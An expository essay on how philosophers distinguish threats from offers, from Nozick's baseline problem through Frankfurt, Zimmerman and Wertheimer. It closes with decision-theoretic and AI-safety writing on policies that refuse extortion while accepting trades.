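# Telling threats from offers: Nozick's baseline problem and policies that ignore threats

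## Nozick's definition of coercion and the problem of the baseline

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what another person does. Since the late 1960s, most philosophers who write about it have treated the conditional threat ("do this, or I will do that to you") as the central case. But ordinary trade has the same form. A baker who hands over bread only if the customer pays attaches a consequence to the customer's choice, just as a robber does. An account of coercion therefore needs a way to tell threats from offers, and so does anyone who wants to refuse every threat on principle but still accept ordinary trades.

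The wording of a proposal doesn't settle whether it is a threat or an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life", which a robber might say to someone in an alley, or a pharmaceutical company to a patient who will die without its drug. Call the proposer P and the recipient Q. In both cases Q ends up either alive and poorer or dead, but the robber is robbing her, while the company is quite possibly saving her life.

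Whether a proposal counts as coercive matters morally. Kiener points out in *Coercion* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that coerced consent to sex or to a medical procedure is invalid, and that a person who damages property under coercion is normally not to blame, or less to blame. Many theorists also hold that threats restrict Q's freedom while offers extend it. Coercion is usually thought to be a wrong that needs a justification, but few people think it is never justified, since no society seems able to function without some authorised use of it.

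### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, set the terms of the modern discussion in his essay "Coercion" (1969). Earlier writers, from Aquinas to the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, had mostly identified coercion with force and the threat of force. Nozick left direct force aside and asked when one person, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some act A. He was interested in coercion because of its link with unfreedom, although each can occur without the other. A would-be bank robber who doesn't know that the police will catch and punish him is unfree to rob the bank, though nobody is coercing him. A successful bluff coerces Q, even though the bluffer could never have carried out the threat and Q was free to do A all along.

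Nozick started from a definition by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and amended nearly all of it, one case at a time. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), sets the original beside his changes. In Hart and Honoré's version, P coerces Q into not doing A when P threatens some consequence if Q does A; the threat makes A substantially less eligible, meaning less attractive as a course of conduct; P makes the threat to stop Q from doing A; Q does not do A; and P's words or deeds are part of Q's reason for not doing it.

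Suppose P shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" and means that he will shoot. Q thinks P is pointing out a loose rock overhead, and stops. Every condition seems to hold, but Q was only being careful. So Q has to know that P has threatened her. (The handout's author considers this addition superfluous, on the ground that words nobody understands as a threat are not yet a threat at all.)

Or suppose Q understands the threat and doesn't mind the harm, but realises how upset P would be if she did A, and doesn't do it because she wants to spare him. P's words are part of her reason, but he hasn't coerced her. Nozick therefore required that Q act at least partly to avoid the threatened consequence or make it less likely. He also changed the eligibility condition so that the consequence itself, and not just P's utterance, must make A less attractive.

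Nozick dropped the requirement that P want Q to comply because of a counterexample in which a social scientist threatens people to collect data on their reactions. The scientist will carry out the threat if they defy him, but he has no desire for them to comply. The handout gives a more familiar variant, in which P demands Q's money on pain of death after betting a friend that Q will refuse. If Q pays, P has surely coerced her, even though he loses his bet. Nozick kept a weaker condition about P's reasons for choosing the consequence.

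Nozick's last amendment responds to a case in which a man tells Q, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." Q falls silent because talking is pointless if he can't hear her, but she would have suffered nothing by going on. Nozick did not count this as coercion, so he added the condition that the consequence must leave Q worse off.

With the amendments in place, P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

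1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A (or to have someone else bring it about), and knows that he is threatening this.
2. With that consequence attached, A is substantially less eligible for Q than it was without it.
3. Part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it worsens Q's alternative of doing A.
4. Q does not do A.
5. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to avoid the consequence or lessen its likelihood.
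6. Q knows that P has made the threat.
7. The consequence would leave Q, having done A, worse off.

Under condition 4, a person who refuses has not been coerced. If the victim runs away, the robber has made a threat but has at most attempted coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later writers accept this, though some prefer to treat coercion as a technique that P can use unsuccessfully. This disagreement hardly matters to someone who intends to refuse threats. She needs to know what counts as a threat, and condition 1 uses the word without defining it.

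### Threats and warnings

Nozick also uses condition 3 to distinguish threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells his workers, shortly before they vote on whether to unionize, that he will close the business if the union wins. If he would rather stay open, and commits himself to closing only so that they vote against the union, he is threatening them. He is also threatening them if he is indifferent between closing and staying open and chooses closing to deter them from voting for the union. But if he would rather close than deal with a union, and tells them so only to inform them, he is warning them.

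The difficult case is an employer who really would close and truthfully says so in the hope of swaying the vote. The handout marks this case as disputed. Read strictly, condition 3 makes his statement a warning, because the condition concerns P's reason for deciding to close, and his wish to influence the workers explains only why he told them. Similarly, a teacher might tell a lazy student that he is going to fail, hoping to get him to work, and it would be odd to say that she is threatening him.

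One can still doubt how much should depend on this distinction. All four employers present their workers with the same two outcomes, and the workers cannot see anyone's motives. An employer who would rather stay open has good reason to pretend otherwise.

### Better or worse than what?

Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparison with what he called the "normal or natural or expected course of events". P makes a threat if P's intervention makes the consequences of Q's act worse than they would have been in that course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. Later writers call this point of comparison the baseline.

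In Nozick's definition, A is the act that P wants to prevent, so Q refuses by doing A. In most of the later literature, A is the act that P wants done, so Q complies by doing A. The discussion below follows the later usage.

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner compared three values in *Individual Liberty* (1975), as Stevens (1988) reports in *Coercive Offers*. In his scheme, *a* is the value to Q of complying, *b* is the value to Q of refusing, and *n* is the value to Q of what would have happened if P had made no proposal. An offer is a proposal where *a* > *b* = *n*, and a threat is one where *n* > *a* > *b*. Steiner called a mixture of the two a "throffer". In a throffer, *a* > *n* > *b*, so Q does better by complying, and worse by refusing, than if P had made no proposal.

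To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in "your money or your life", staying alive is worth 1,000 to Q, her money is worth 100, and death is worth 0 however much money she has.

| Proposal | *n* | *a* | *b* | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robber's | 1,100 | 1,000 | 0 | *n* > *a* > *b*, a threat |
| The drug company's | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | *a* > *b* = *n*, an offer |
| That of a robber who gives Q a watch worth 200 in return | 1,100 | 1,200 | 0 | *a* > *n* > *b*, a throffer |

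The robber and the company present Q with the same *a* and the same *b*. She gains 1,000 by complying in either case, so she has equally strong reason to pay. Only *n* differs, because the passer-by was going to live and the patient was going to die. Whether the proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on *n*, which describes something that didn't happen, and so does everything that follows from that label, including whether P may keep the money.

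Stevens found that Steiner's orderings wrongly exclude bad offers and feeble threats. Suppose P offers Q a handful of beans for her cow, and the cow is worth 50 to her and the beans 1. Then *a* is 1 while *b* and *n* are both 50. Because *a* is not greater than *b*, Steiner's criteria don't count this as an offer, though it plainly is one. Similarly, someone who says "your money or I'll give you a scolding" is threatening Q, even if she would much rather take the scolding.

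Stevens argued that the trouble lies in *n*, which covers only the case where Q keeps her cow, not what she would have got by giving it up if P had made no proposal. He therefore replaced *n* with two quantities that assume P makes no proposal: *c*, the value to Q of doing A, and *d*, the value to her of not doing A. P makes an offer when he makes complying better for Q without changing the value of refusing (*a* > *c* and *b* = *d*). He makes a threat when he makes refusing worse without changing the value of complying (*d* > *b* and *a* = *c*), and a throffer when he makes complying better and refusing worse (*a* > *c* and *d* > *b*). These definitions classify the beans proposal correctly, since giving the cow away for nothing would have brought Q 0 and P's proposal brings her 1.

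This is an improvement, and it is closer to Nozick, who compared the consequences of one act with and without P's intervention. But *c* and *d*, like *n*, are values in a world without the proposal, so we still have to specify what that world is like. This is obvious in the robbery, but not in Nozick's best-known cases.

### The addict, the drowning man and the slave

P normally sells Q drugs for $20. Today P refuses the money and says Q can have the drugs free, but only if Q beats up a particular man. Nozick thought that P is both threatening to withhold the drugs and offering them as payment for the beating. In a second version of the case, P is a stranger who knows that Q is an addict. The police arrested Q's usual supplier this morning, P had nothing to do with the arrest, and P proposes the same deal. Nozick thought that in this case P is only making an offer.

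Suppose the drugs are worth 60 to Q, and the risk and disgust of the beating take away 30. With either man, Q then gets *a* = 30 by accepting and *b* = 0 by refusing. With the stranger, *n* is 0, since without him Q would have had no drugs today, and the values are ordered as in an offer. With the regular supplier, *n* is 40, the value of the drugs less their usual price, and the values are ordered as in a threat. If Q depends on this supplier, the supplier's proposal is a throffer on Stevens's criteria, which is close to Nozick's double verdict. But if another dealer nearby sells at $20, Q loses nothing by refusing, and the proposal is a plain offer.

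An obvious objection is that the supplier has merely changed his price. By Stevens's criteria, any monopolist who raises a price is making a throffer, but he conceded that it seems more accurate to say that P has cancelled his old offer and made a less favourable one. The handout raises the same objection with the example of a shop that has sold bread at ten lira for a year and one day raises the price steeply. The new price may be unfair, but it would be strange to call it a threat.

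If that's right, a history of dealing on certain terms isn't enough to put those terms into the baseline. Otherwise, we need to know how long the history has to be. Letting history set the baseline also has an unpleasant consequence. If the supplier insists on beatings every week for a year, beatings become part of the normal terms, and the same proposal that was a threat in January is an offer by December because Q kept giving in.

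The case of a drowning man raises a different difficulty. Q is drowning, and P, who could pull him out, will do so for a fee. P is threatening to leave Q worse off than normal if people normally rescue the drowning, but is offering to save his life if they normally pass by. Asking what would have happened without the proposal doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the answer depends on P's character. On that test, P is making a threat if he is fairly decent and would have rescued Q for free had he not decided to try for some money, but an offer if he is callous and would have let Q drown. Few people would want a test that clears P of coercion because he is more callous.

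In Nozick's most discussed case, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with anything the slave has done. Today he says that he will not beat the slave tomorrow if and only if the slave now does A. If the beating is worth −50 and the trouble of doing A is worth −10, then *a* is −10 and *b* is −50. Since the slave would have been beaten anyway, *n* is also −50, so the owner has made an offer, which the slave might even welcome. Yet it seems clear that a man who does A to escape a beating is acting under a threat.

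Nozick explained this by distinguishing two senses of "expected". One can expect that the owner will beat the slave, because he does so every morning, and one can also morally expect him not to. The first sense gives the expected baseline, which Kiener calls statistical and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls predictive. The second gives the moral baseline, which is what would happen if P acted as morality requires. On the moral baseline, *n* is at least 0 (more, if one adds that nobody should own the man in the first place), so the ordering becomes *n* > *a* > *b* and the proposal is a threat. The two baselines usually coincide. For example, people don't normally shoot those who keep their wallets, and they have no right to, so nobody disputes that the robber's proposal is a threat.

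The addict case is an objection to always using the moral baseline. Morality presumably does not require a dealer to keep supplying drugs at $20, and may well require him to stop. Relative to the moral baseline, then, the regular supplier makes Q no worse off by withholding the drugs, so the proposal Nozick considers a threat would not count as one.

Nozick tentatively proposed letting the recipient's preferences decide. His rule applies only when the expected and moral baselines diverge, and it selects whichever is, in the words that Kiener quotes, "the course of events that the recipient of the action prefers". The slave prefers the morally required course, in which nobody beats him, so his owner is threatening him. The addict prefers the usual course, in which he gets his drugs for $20, so his supplier is threatening him too. The recipient cannot choose a third baseline, such as one in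 which the owner pays the slave a pension.

In Steiner's notation, the rule sets *n* equal to its value on the expected baseline or its value on the moral one, whichever is larger. Many proposals therefore count as threats, since P avoids making one only if refusal leaves Q no worse off than he would be on *both* baselines. Suppose an uncle has paid his nephew's rent for years, with no duty to do so, and now says he will continue only if the nephew comes for Christmas. By this rule he is making a threat, because the nephew prefers the usual course of events to the one in which his uncle does only what he must. Some readers will accept that result, and others will think it wrongly treats a gift as something the uncle owes.

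Neither Stevens nor the handout's author thinks the slave case calls for a moral baseline. Stevens thinks the owner makes a coercive offer, while the handout's author would call it an immoral offer and keep the baseline morally neutral. Others have kept the moral baseline and dropped the appeal to preference. Even if we accept Nozick's rule, it helps with only some of the hard cases. It settles the case of the drowning man, Q, if P has a duty to rescue him for free, since Q will certainly prefer that P do his duty. If the rescue is so dangerous that P has no such duty, the moral baseline doesn't help Q, and the answer again depends on what people in P's position normally do. The dealer and baker cases are harder still, because someone has to decide whether last year's price belongs to the expected course of events before Q can say which course he prefers.

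## Rival baselines and the objections to each

### Frankfurt's subtraction test

Harry Frankfurt thought that last year's price should not enter the baseline. In "Coercion and Moral Responsibility" (1973), he objected to Nozick that the normal course of events is too unstable to measure threats by. His example, as in the bread shop case, is a merchant who raises his prices. A course handout, *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), summarises the objection.

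Frankfurt instead compared the proposal with what would happen if P did not intervene in the way he proposes, which the handout calls the subtraction baseline. P is making a threat if his intervention leaves Q worse off than she would be without it, and an offer if it leaves her better off. The merchant's intervention is to hand over goods for money. Without it, the customer keeps her money and has no goods, just as she would if she refused the new price. He is therefore making an offer, whatever he charged last year.

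The test also gives the intuitive verdict on Nozick's slave. The owner's intervention is the beating, and without it nobody would beat the slave, so the owner is threatening him. We can reach this result without asking what anyone owes the slave.

But what counts as the intervention? Stevens gives two cases in which the test seems to go wrong. A parent tells a child that she will get no pocket money if she keeps misbehaving. The parent's intervention is to pay, and without it the child gets nothing, so by Frankfurt's test the parent is offering to buy good behaviour. Most children would call it a threat. A magistrate tells an offender that he will not fine her if she pleads guilty. His intervention is the fine, so the test makes this a threat, while Stevens considers it an offer. The magistrate's proposal has the same form as the slave owner's, and the test cannot separate them. (Some readers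 will think the magistrate is making a threat too, in which case only the pocket money counts against Frankfurt.)

Frankfurt replied that proposing to withhold a benefit is a threat when Q cannot get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and P demands something unfair or improper in return. The addict's regular supplier is therefore threatening him if the addict has no other dealer, since it is improper to demand that he beat someone up.

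Stevens accepts that Q must depend on P but rejects the other two conditions. Suppose P owes Q a million dollars and says he will repay it only if she does A. He is threatening her even if she is too rich to need the money, though the threat is then weak. Or suppose an employer tells an embezzler, who could not find another job, that he will keep her on only if she stops. His demand is fair, but he is still threatening to sack her. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, uses a similar example from the philosopher Daniel Lyons against Frankfurt. A donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. He owes the college nothing and his demand is just, but the college would surely feel threatened.

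One could answer the debt case by saying that the million dollars already belongs to Q, so P is taking something from her, not just failing to give it. But this answer relies on a moral judgement about her rights, and the condition about an unfair price needs a moral judgement too. Commentators disagree about how to classify Frankfurt. *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) lists him among those who build morality into the definition of coercion, while *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) lists him among those who oppose or avoid doing so.

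### Zimmerman's prevention test

Zimmerman wanted an account of coercion that made no reference to rights. He was writing about workers who must take a bad job or starve. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson held that the labour market coerces workers without capital because they have no choice. Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that such workers choose voluntarily as long as everyone else has acted within their rights. Zimmerman objected that both sides thought they were arguing about freedom, but on Nozick's view they would have to settle whether capitalism was just before they could say whether it was coercive. By then, he suggested, nobody would care whether it was coercive.

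Lyons kept both of Nozick's baselines. On his test, an offer that Q is rationally reluctant to accept is coercive if she knows she has a right to the benefit on easier terms, or that P would have given it to her on easier terms if he hadn't seen a chance to trade. Zimmerman disliked needing two explanations of why coercion is wrong, one for cases where P violates a prior duty and another for cases where he doesn't. He thought coercion was wrong because it undermines freedom, and a broken duty doesn't explain that.

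His solution was to use the expected baseline throughout, accept that the slave owner is making an offer, and deny that this clears him. An offer is coercive, on his account, if and only if:

1. there is a feasible alternative starting point that Q would strongly prefer to her actual one, and
2. P prevents her from having it.

The slave would much rather not be a slave, and his owner stops him from leaving. It makes no difference whether this owner was the one who enslaved him.

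Zimmerman illustrates the second condition with two factory owners on an island. A kidnaps Q, abandons him on the beach, and comes back the next day to offer him a miserable job as an alternative to starving. B, who owns the only other factory, gets to Q first and offers equally bad terms. Both exploit Q, but only A coerces him. Similarly, a rescuer who demands a drowning man's life savings coerces him if the rescuer pushed him in or secretly removed the life jacket from his boat, but not if the rescuer was only passing by. A seller who corners the market in penicillin and charges an outrageous price coerces his infected customer. If an accident destroys everyone else's stock and he charges the same price, he only exploits her.

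This improves on asking what P would have done without the proposal, because a rescuer can no longer escape the charge by being callous. The verdict depends on how Q got into the water, but it may not settle whether Q has to pay. Zimmerman grants that a promise to the passer-by is probably just as void as a promise to the man who pushed Q in.

Stevens argues that offers can coerce, which many philosophers would deny. If only threats could coerce, he says, two otherwise identical proposals would differ morally just because one was a threat and the other an offer. He describes two highwaymen. One points a gun at a traveller and says "Your money or your life." The other points a gun and says "I am going to kill you", and some time later, with the gun still at her head, says "Your money or your life." By then she expects to die, so his proposal improves her prospects and is an offer, but nobody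 would accept that as a defence. Since there is no moral difference between the two men, and threats can coerce, offers can too.

The obvious response is that the second highwayman made a single threat in two steps, and that the right baseline is the situation before he drew his gun. This seems correct, but it means that a test has to take earlier events into account, as Zimmerman's prevention condition does, and not just the situation immediately before the proposal. Otherwise P could turn a threat into an offer by first making Q's situation worse.

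It is less clear how far back to look, or what to count as prevention. An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's article put two cases to him. In both, Q needs a car to earn a living and has driven one for years, until P takes it and offers to return it if Q performs a disagreeable task. In the first case Q bought the car and P is a thief, while in the second Q stole the car from P, who is taking it back. P prevents Q from having the car in both cases, so the test treats the two offers alike. Zimmerman admitted that he was unsure about the second case and suggested that we might have to give up a few intuitions. I suspect most people would be reluctant to do so here, since they would have to accept that an owner coerces a thief by setting terms for the use of his own car.

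An encyclopedia entry also called *Coercive Wage Offers* describes a related objection that the legal theorist Lawrence Alexander raised in 1983. Capitalists could give all their capital to the workers, who would prefer this, but the capitalists resist it, so essentially every wage offer counts as coercive. Zimmerman's distinction between preventing and not giving supplies a reply. P's loss counts against the feasibility of an alternative when he merely fails to give Q what she needs, but not when he actively prevents her from getting it. A capitalist who keeps his factory is merely not giving it away, so his loss counts against the feasibility of handing it over.

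But he also calls the police if the workers try to take the factory. Whether that is prevention seems to depend on who owns the factory, just as the car cases seem to depend on who owns the car. In a milder case, workers in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to buy a steel plant that its owner was closing, but nobody would lend them the capital. Zimmerman left open whether the lenders had prevented an alternative or only declined to help.

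### Wertheimer's moral baseline

If the analysis repeatedly has to appeal to ownership, perhaps the test should include it from the start. Alan Wertheimer, whose *Coercion* (1987) is the standard defence of a moral baseline, distinguished three ways of setting a baseline. Another course handout, *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), applies them to a case in which A will rescue the drowning B for $10,000.

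- The statistical test uses the expected baseline. B would drown, so A is making an offer.
- The moral test uses the moral baseline, so A is making a threat if he has a duty to rescue B for free.
- The phenomenological test asks how B sees the proposal. The handout puts this baseline at drowning too, though a man who had already watched the boat turn towards him might feel robbed.

Wertheimer did not think one set of conditions would serve every purpose. For example, pressure that invalidates a confession may not be enough to relieve someone of responsibility for a crime.

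The moral test works best for deciding whether P may keep the money. Garnett adapts a pair of cases from Wertheimer in which B urgently needs medicine. A private pharmacist sells it to her for $50, a reasonable price she can easily afford. A publicly funded pharmacist, who must dispense it for free, demands a $50 kickback. B has the same need and pays the same amount in both cases, but only the public pharmacist wrongs her and owes her the money back, because she already had a right to the medicine. The moral test also handles the price rise more neatly than Nozick's rule does, since customers have no right to last year's price, however long they have been paying it.

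Blackmail is a harder case for the moral baseline. Stevens compares a blackmailer who threatens to reveal an affair with one who threatens to report an attempt to pervert the course of justice. If citizens have a duty to report the crime, then on the moral baseline the second blackmailer reports it, so his proposal to stay silent counts as an offer. Yet we would call both proposals threats. Garnett adds a case in which A tells B, who is desperately in love with A, that the relationship will end unless B leaves a religious community. A has every right to end the relationship, so the proposal isn't coercive by the moral test, but many people think it is.

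Wertheimer and the legal scholar Mitchell Berman reply that these people may be coerced in some sense, but not in one that makes the other party's act wrong, excuses their own actions, or voids their agreements. This is a good answer for deciding whether to enforce a contract, but it is less useful for deciding whether the rules under which people make contracts are fair.

### A dilemma about justice

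Critics of an economic system often call it coercive as a reason for thinking it unjust. The trouble with both kinds of baseline can be put as an argument that this can't work:

1. A proposal is coercive only if it leaves Q worse off than some baseline.
2. A baseline either depends on what people owe one another or does not.
3. If it does, we have to know what P owes Q before we can say that he is coercing her.
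4. In that case, "coercive" is not independent evidence that an arrangement is unjust, because we needed a theory of rights to apply the word.
5. If the baseline does not depend on what people owe one another, it is just some other way things could be, and every arrangement leaves somebody with fewer options than some alternative would.
6. In that case every arrangement is coercive, and saying so is no objection to any one of them.

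Step 4 is the circularity objection that Zimmerman made to Nozick. Zwolinski's *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) makes it against libertarians who define voluntary exchange as non-coercive, a definition that will persuade only people who already accept their view of property. The objection is sound, but it applies only to those who argue from coercion to injustice. A court that already knows who owns the car can use a moral baseline without arguing in a circle.

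Zwolinski's example for steps 5 and 6 is Robert Hale, a Columbia law professor who argued in 1923 that private property is a right to exclude others, enforced by the state. A factory owner can set terms for working there because the police will remove anyone who enters without permission. The owner therefore coerces the workers, and the workers coerce the owner by withholding their labour. Hale meant this as a description, not a criticism. He concluded that transferring control of the factory to public officials would not change the total amount of constraint.

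Zwolinski replies with a "bodily integrity test". Like a property right, a person's right over her own body lets her exclude others, is enforced by the state, and limits what others can do. By Hale's reasoning, someone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who will die without it. Zwolinski regards this as a reductio. Hale could accept the conclusion, since he didn't think that calling something coercive condemned it, but then his modern followers can't use the word to condemn markets. Zwolinski calls the underlying fault "baseline nihilism". If any alternative arrangement can serve as the baseline, there is as much coercion in Sweden as in North Korea.

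His own proposal is to separate whether coercion exists from how much it matters. Coercion exists when someone's institutionally backed power restricts another person's options, which is a question of fact. How much it matters depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly the power bears on the person. It therefore matters a lot in a company town with one employer, and fairly little in a competitive labour market with a safety net. One reader of his summary objected that an ordinary bandit has no institution behind him, which looks like a problem with the definition, but an easy one to fix. A more serious limitation is that someone who wants to refuse threats and accept offers can't tell them apart by their degree of moral significance.

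Step 5 also generalizes too quickly from Hale's baseline, which is only one of the non-moral ones and an unusually permissive one. Frankfurt and Zimmerman compare Q's situation with what she would have had but for something P does, and the healthy person did not cause the patient's kidney disease. So a non-moral test need not imply that coercion is everywhere. But it does need an agreed account of what P is doing to Q, because without one, refusing to be a donor can look like preventing a transplant.

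### Two ways of changing the question

Garnett thinks the two sides have been defining different things. Coercion can be a wrong that P does to Q, and Garnett accepts a moral test for this sense, on which P coerces Q only if he proposes to violate her rights, all things considered. Coercion can also be a bad, something that makes Q's life go worse even if nobody has wronged her. In this second sense, which requires no judgement about rights, P coerces Q when he gets her to act by leaving her no other bearable option, or making her believe she has none, and does so for purposes she doesn't share.

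A robber both wrongs his victim and subjects him to his will. But suppose A offers B, who is extremely poor, $1,000 for a kidney, and B sees no other way to avoid starving. If A bears no responsibility for B's poverty and owes him nothing, A may not be wronging him, but B is still subject to A's will. This would still be true if A paid a million dollars, although it would be harder to say that A was exploiting him. Now suppose a corrupt customs official threatens to seize a wealthy traveller's necktie, which would cost $110 to replace, unless he pays a $100 bribe. The official wrongs the traveller, but the traveller could easily refuse.

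The distinction explains why people disagree about these cases, but the second sense is broad. The private pharmacist's customer seems to meet its conditions too, if she has nowhere else to buy her medicine. Garnett can accept this, because he claims only that subjection is one bad among others, and she is right to put up with it for the medicine. But then coercion in this sense is often no reason to turn a proposal down.

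Anderson focuses on the coercer instead. Most writers since Nozick have treated coercion as pressure on Q's will, so they have needed a baseline to show whether P has made her choices worse. Anderson returns to the older view of coercion as enforcement, in which P uses, or threatens to use, a power to stop Q from doing most of what she might want to do. Killing, injuring and imprisoning people are the central examples. Control over food, water or housing can work the same way when few people hold it.

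This approach doesn't require deciding who is in the right. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), Anderson compares a gunman robbing a passer-by with a policeman who threatens violence to stop the robbery. Only the gunman acts wrongly, but both use the same technique. We need a name for that technique to explain why the state may forbid private groups from enforcing even noble aims.

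Looking at power also helps explain why threats work. Suppose Smith demands $50 from Jones and says that otherwise he will smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer. Once Jones has refused, smashing the car may bring Smith only trouble, so it is unclear why Jones should believe him. Threats from states and Mafias are credible because they have a reputation to protect, and a robber's are credible because he can often take by force what his victim won't hand over. Anderson says bluffers free-ride on the record of people who carried out their threats. We can use a baseline to judge how bad the threatened outcome would be for Jones, but not whether Smith has any reason to bring it about.

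Threats against third parties are more awkward for Anderson. The owners of a rabbit called Toby announced online that they would kill and cook him unless people who objected paid $50,000. Anderson denies that they coerced anyone into paying. A kidnapper can coerce parents, who have an obligation to protect their child, but Toby's sympathisers had no such obligation. He argues that if concern were enough, anyone who strongly disapproved of someone else's conduct could claim to be coerced. That is a reasonable worry about the word "coercion", but a person deciding whether to pay would still want to know whether the owners would have cooked Toby anyway, which is a question about the baseline.

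The table below applies the main tests, assuming that the rescuer came across the drowning man by chance and wants $10,000.

| Test | Slave | Drowning man | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected baseline | Offer | Offer, unless people normally rescue for free | Threat, if the old price counts as normal |
| Subtraction | Threat | Offer, but a threat if the fee is unfair | Offer, unless the buyer has no other source, needs the goods and faces an unfair price |
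| Prevention | Coercive offer | Non-coercive offer | Not coercive, unless the seller blocks better terms |
| Moral baseline | Threat | Threat, if the rescuer has a duty to help for free | Offer, unless the buyer has a right to the old price |
| Enforcement | Coercion | Exploitation at most | Not coercion, unless the seller controls a crucial good |

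## Policies that refuse threats and accept offers

Philosophers proposed these tests mainly to settle questions of blame, consent and freedom. Someone deciding in advance how to answer proposals only needs a baseline that leads people to bring her good deals rather than demands backed by harm. Several writers on decision theory and AI safety have therefore tried to define threats by what happens to people who are known to refuse them.

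### What refusing gains and what it costs

Tobias Baumann gives an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
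| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Like Smith with his sledgehammer, Alice would gain nothing by carrying out her threat once Bob has refused, and pressing the button would cost her $500. She therefore needs a credible commitment, such as a reputation she would lose by backing down. If Bob believes she is committed, he is choosing between $9,000 and nothing, so he pays.

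But Alice loses $500 by committing if Bob won't pay. Let *p* be the probability that he pays. Committing brings Alice 1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one third. If she can predict that Bob will refuse, she does better by leaving him alone. Baumann adds that paying may cost Bob far more than $1,000, because it encourages others to threaten him too.

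If Bob can retaliate, Alice needs a higher probability that he will pay before her threat is worth making. Suppose Bob has a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost her $2,500, so the threat is worth making only if the probability that Bob will pay is greater than 5/7.

Refusing every conditional proposal would be a mistake, though. If a shopkeeper would sell Bob a $1,500 bicycle for $1,000, but knows that he never hands over money in return for anything, she won't offer it, and Bob misses out on a $500 gain. He needs to tell threats from offers, but he can't do so from the payoffs alone because, as Baumann points out, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Compared with the outcome in which Alice presses the button, Bob's payment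 leaves her $1,500 better off and him $9,000 better off, and they could haggle over the amount like any buyer and seller.

Vladimir Nesov raised the same difficulty in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010). Alice's proposal is blackmail only by comparison with the default, in which she leaves Bob alone. But by the time Bob has to answer, he knows the default didn't happen. Unless we can explain why the default still matters, abstaining from harm, such as not blowing up someone's car, looks the same as doing good.

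### Armstrong's model and disputed defaults

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that extortion and trade offers differ in little except the "default point", as he recalls in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. In his model, the extorter either leaves the default in place or makes a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if she resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. This is extortion when:

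1. the extorter prefers surrender to every other outcome;
2. surrender is worse for the victim than the default;
3. carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down, and worse than the default;
4. carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

Alice's proposal meets all four conditions. The last one excludes people who only threaten to walk away from a deal, since walking away leaves the other side where it would have been anyway. None of the conditions concerns fairness. Armstrong notes that many boycotts during the civil rights movement might count as extortion, depending on the default, even though they demanded fair treatment.

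Real opponents often disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union thought a country was entitled to station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were sailing towards the American blockade, one could say that the default was nuclear war, in which case almost nothing would count as extortion because almost any outcome is better than that.

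Armstrong finds the same problem in a pay dispute. The union says a pay cut violates the company's long-standing policy of decent pay, while management says the default is a profitable company and the industry is in decline. If the two sides reach a rough understanding, it is unclear whether that becomes the default for the next round. Or suppose one person has food, another has water, and both will die unless they trade. Death seems a strange default if neither would ever let it happen, but the alternative is to build some minimum trade into the default before bargaining starts.

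His last case is a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back to the couple for a lot of money, which is plainly blackmail. But the couple might only have wandered into a shot of someone else, and then the photographer could say he is charging a reasonable fee to suppress it. He might also choose to work in places where couples meet in secret, hoping for extra income.

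Armstrong concludes that picking some default matters more than picking the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. This is partly right, since a policy of refusing threats deters only those who can tell that their proposals fall under it. If management thinks it is making an offer, but a union that has sworn to refuse threats sees a threat, the result may be a strike that neither side wanted. But any particular default favours one side, so the two sides will probably argue about the default as hard as they would have argued about pay.

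### Defining threats by the effects of a policy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a definition that avoids choosing a default directly. In the discussion of his post *Implicit extortion*, he observed that you are worse off if people expect you to pay extorters, and better off if they expect you to pay trading partners. This difference can be used to define threats and offers. Alice is threatening Bob, because he ends up with $10,000 if she expects him to refuse and $9,000 if she expects him to pay. The shopkeeper is making Bob an offer, because he gets the bicycle only if she expects him to buy it.

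If we still want a baseline, it is what P would do if he thought no deal was possible. A reader of Nesov's post proposed a nearly identical baseline, which is what P would do if he didn't think Q responded to incentives. Norms matter to this baseline only if they affect what P would do.

The drowning man needs to know how callous the rescuer is when deciding whether to pay. The expected baseline's verdict depends on this, which seemed a defect earlier but is useful for his decision.

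A lender who says "Pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" is giving a warning, even though it sounds like a threat. A borrower who ignores it will lose her house, because the lender wants to recover its money whether or not she can be persuaded to pay. She has also already gained from being someone who pays, since the lender wouldn't have lent her the money if it had expected her never to pay. The lender is like Nozick's employer who would rather close than deal with a union and who only warns his workers, and Q gains nothing by refusing to respond to a warning.

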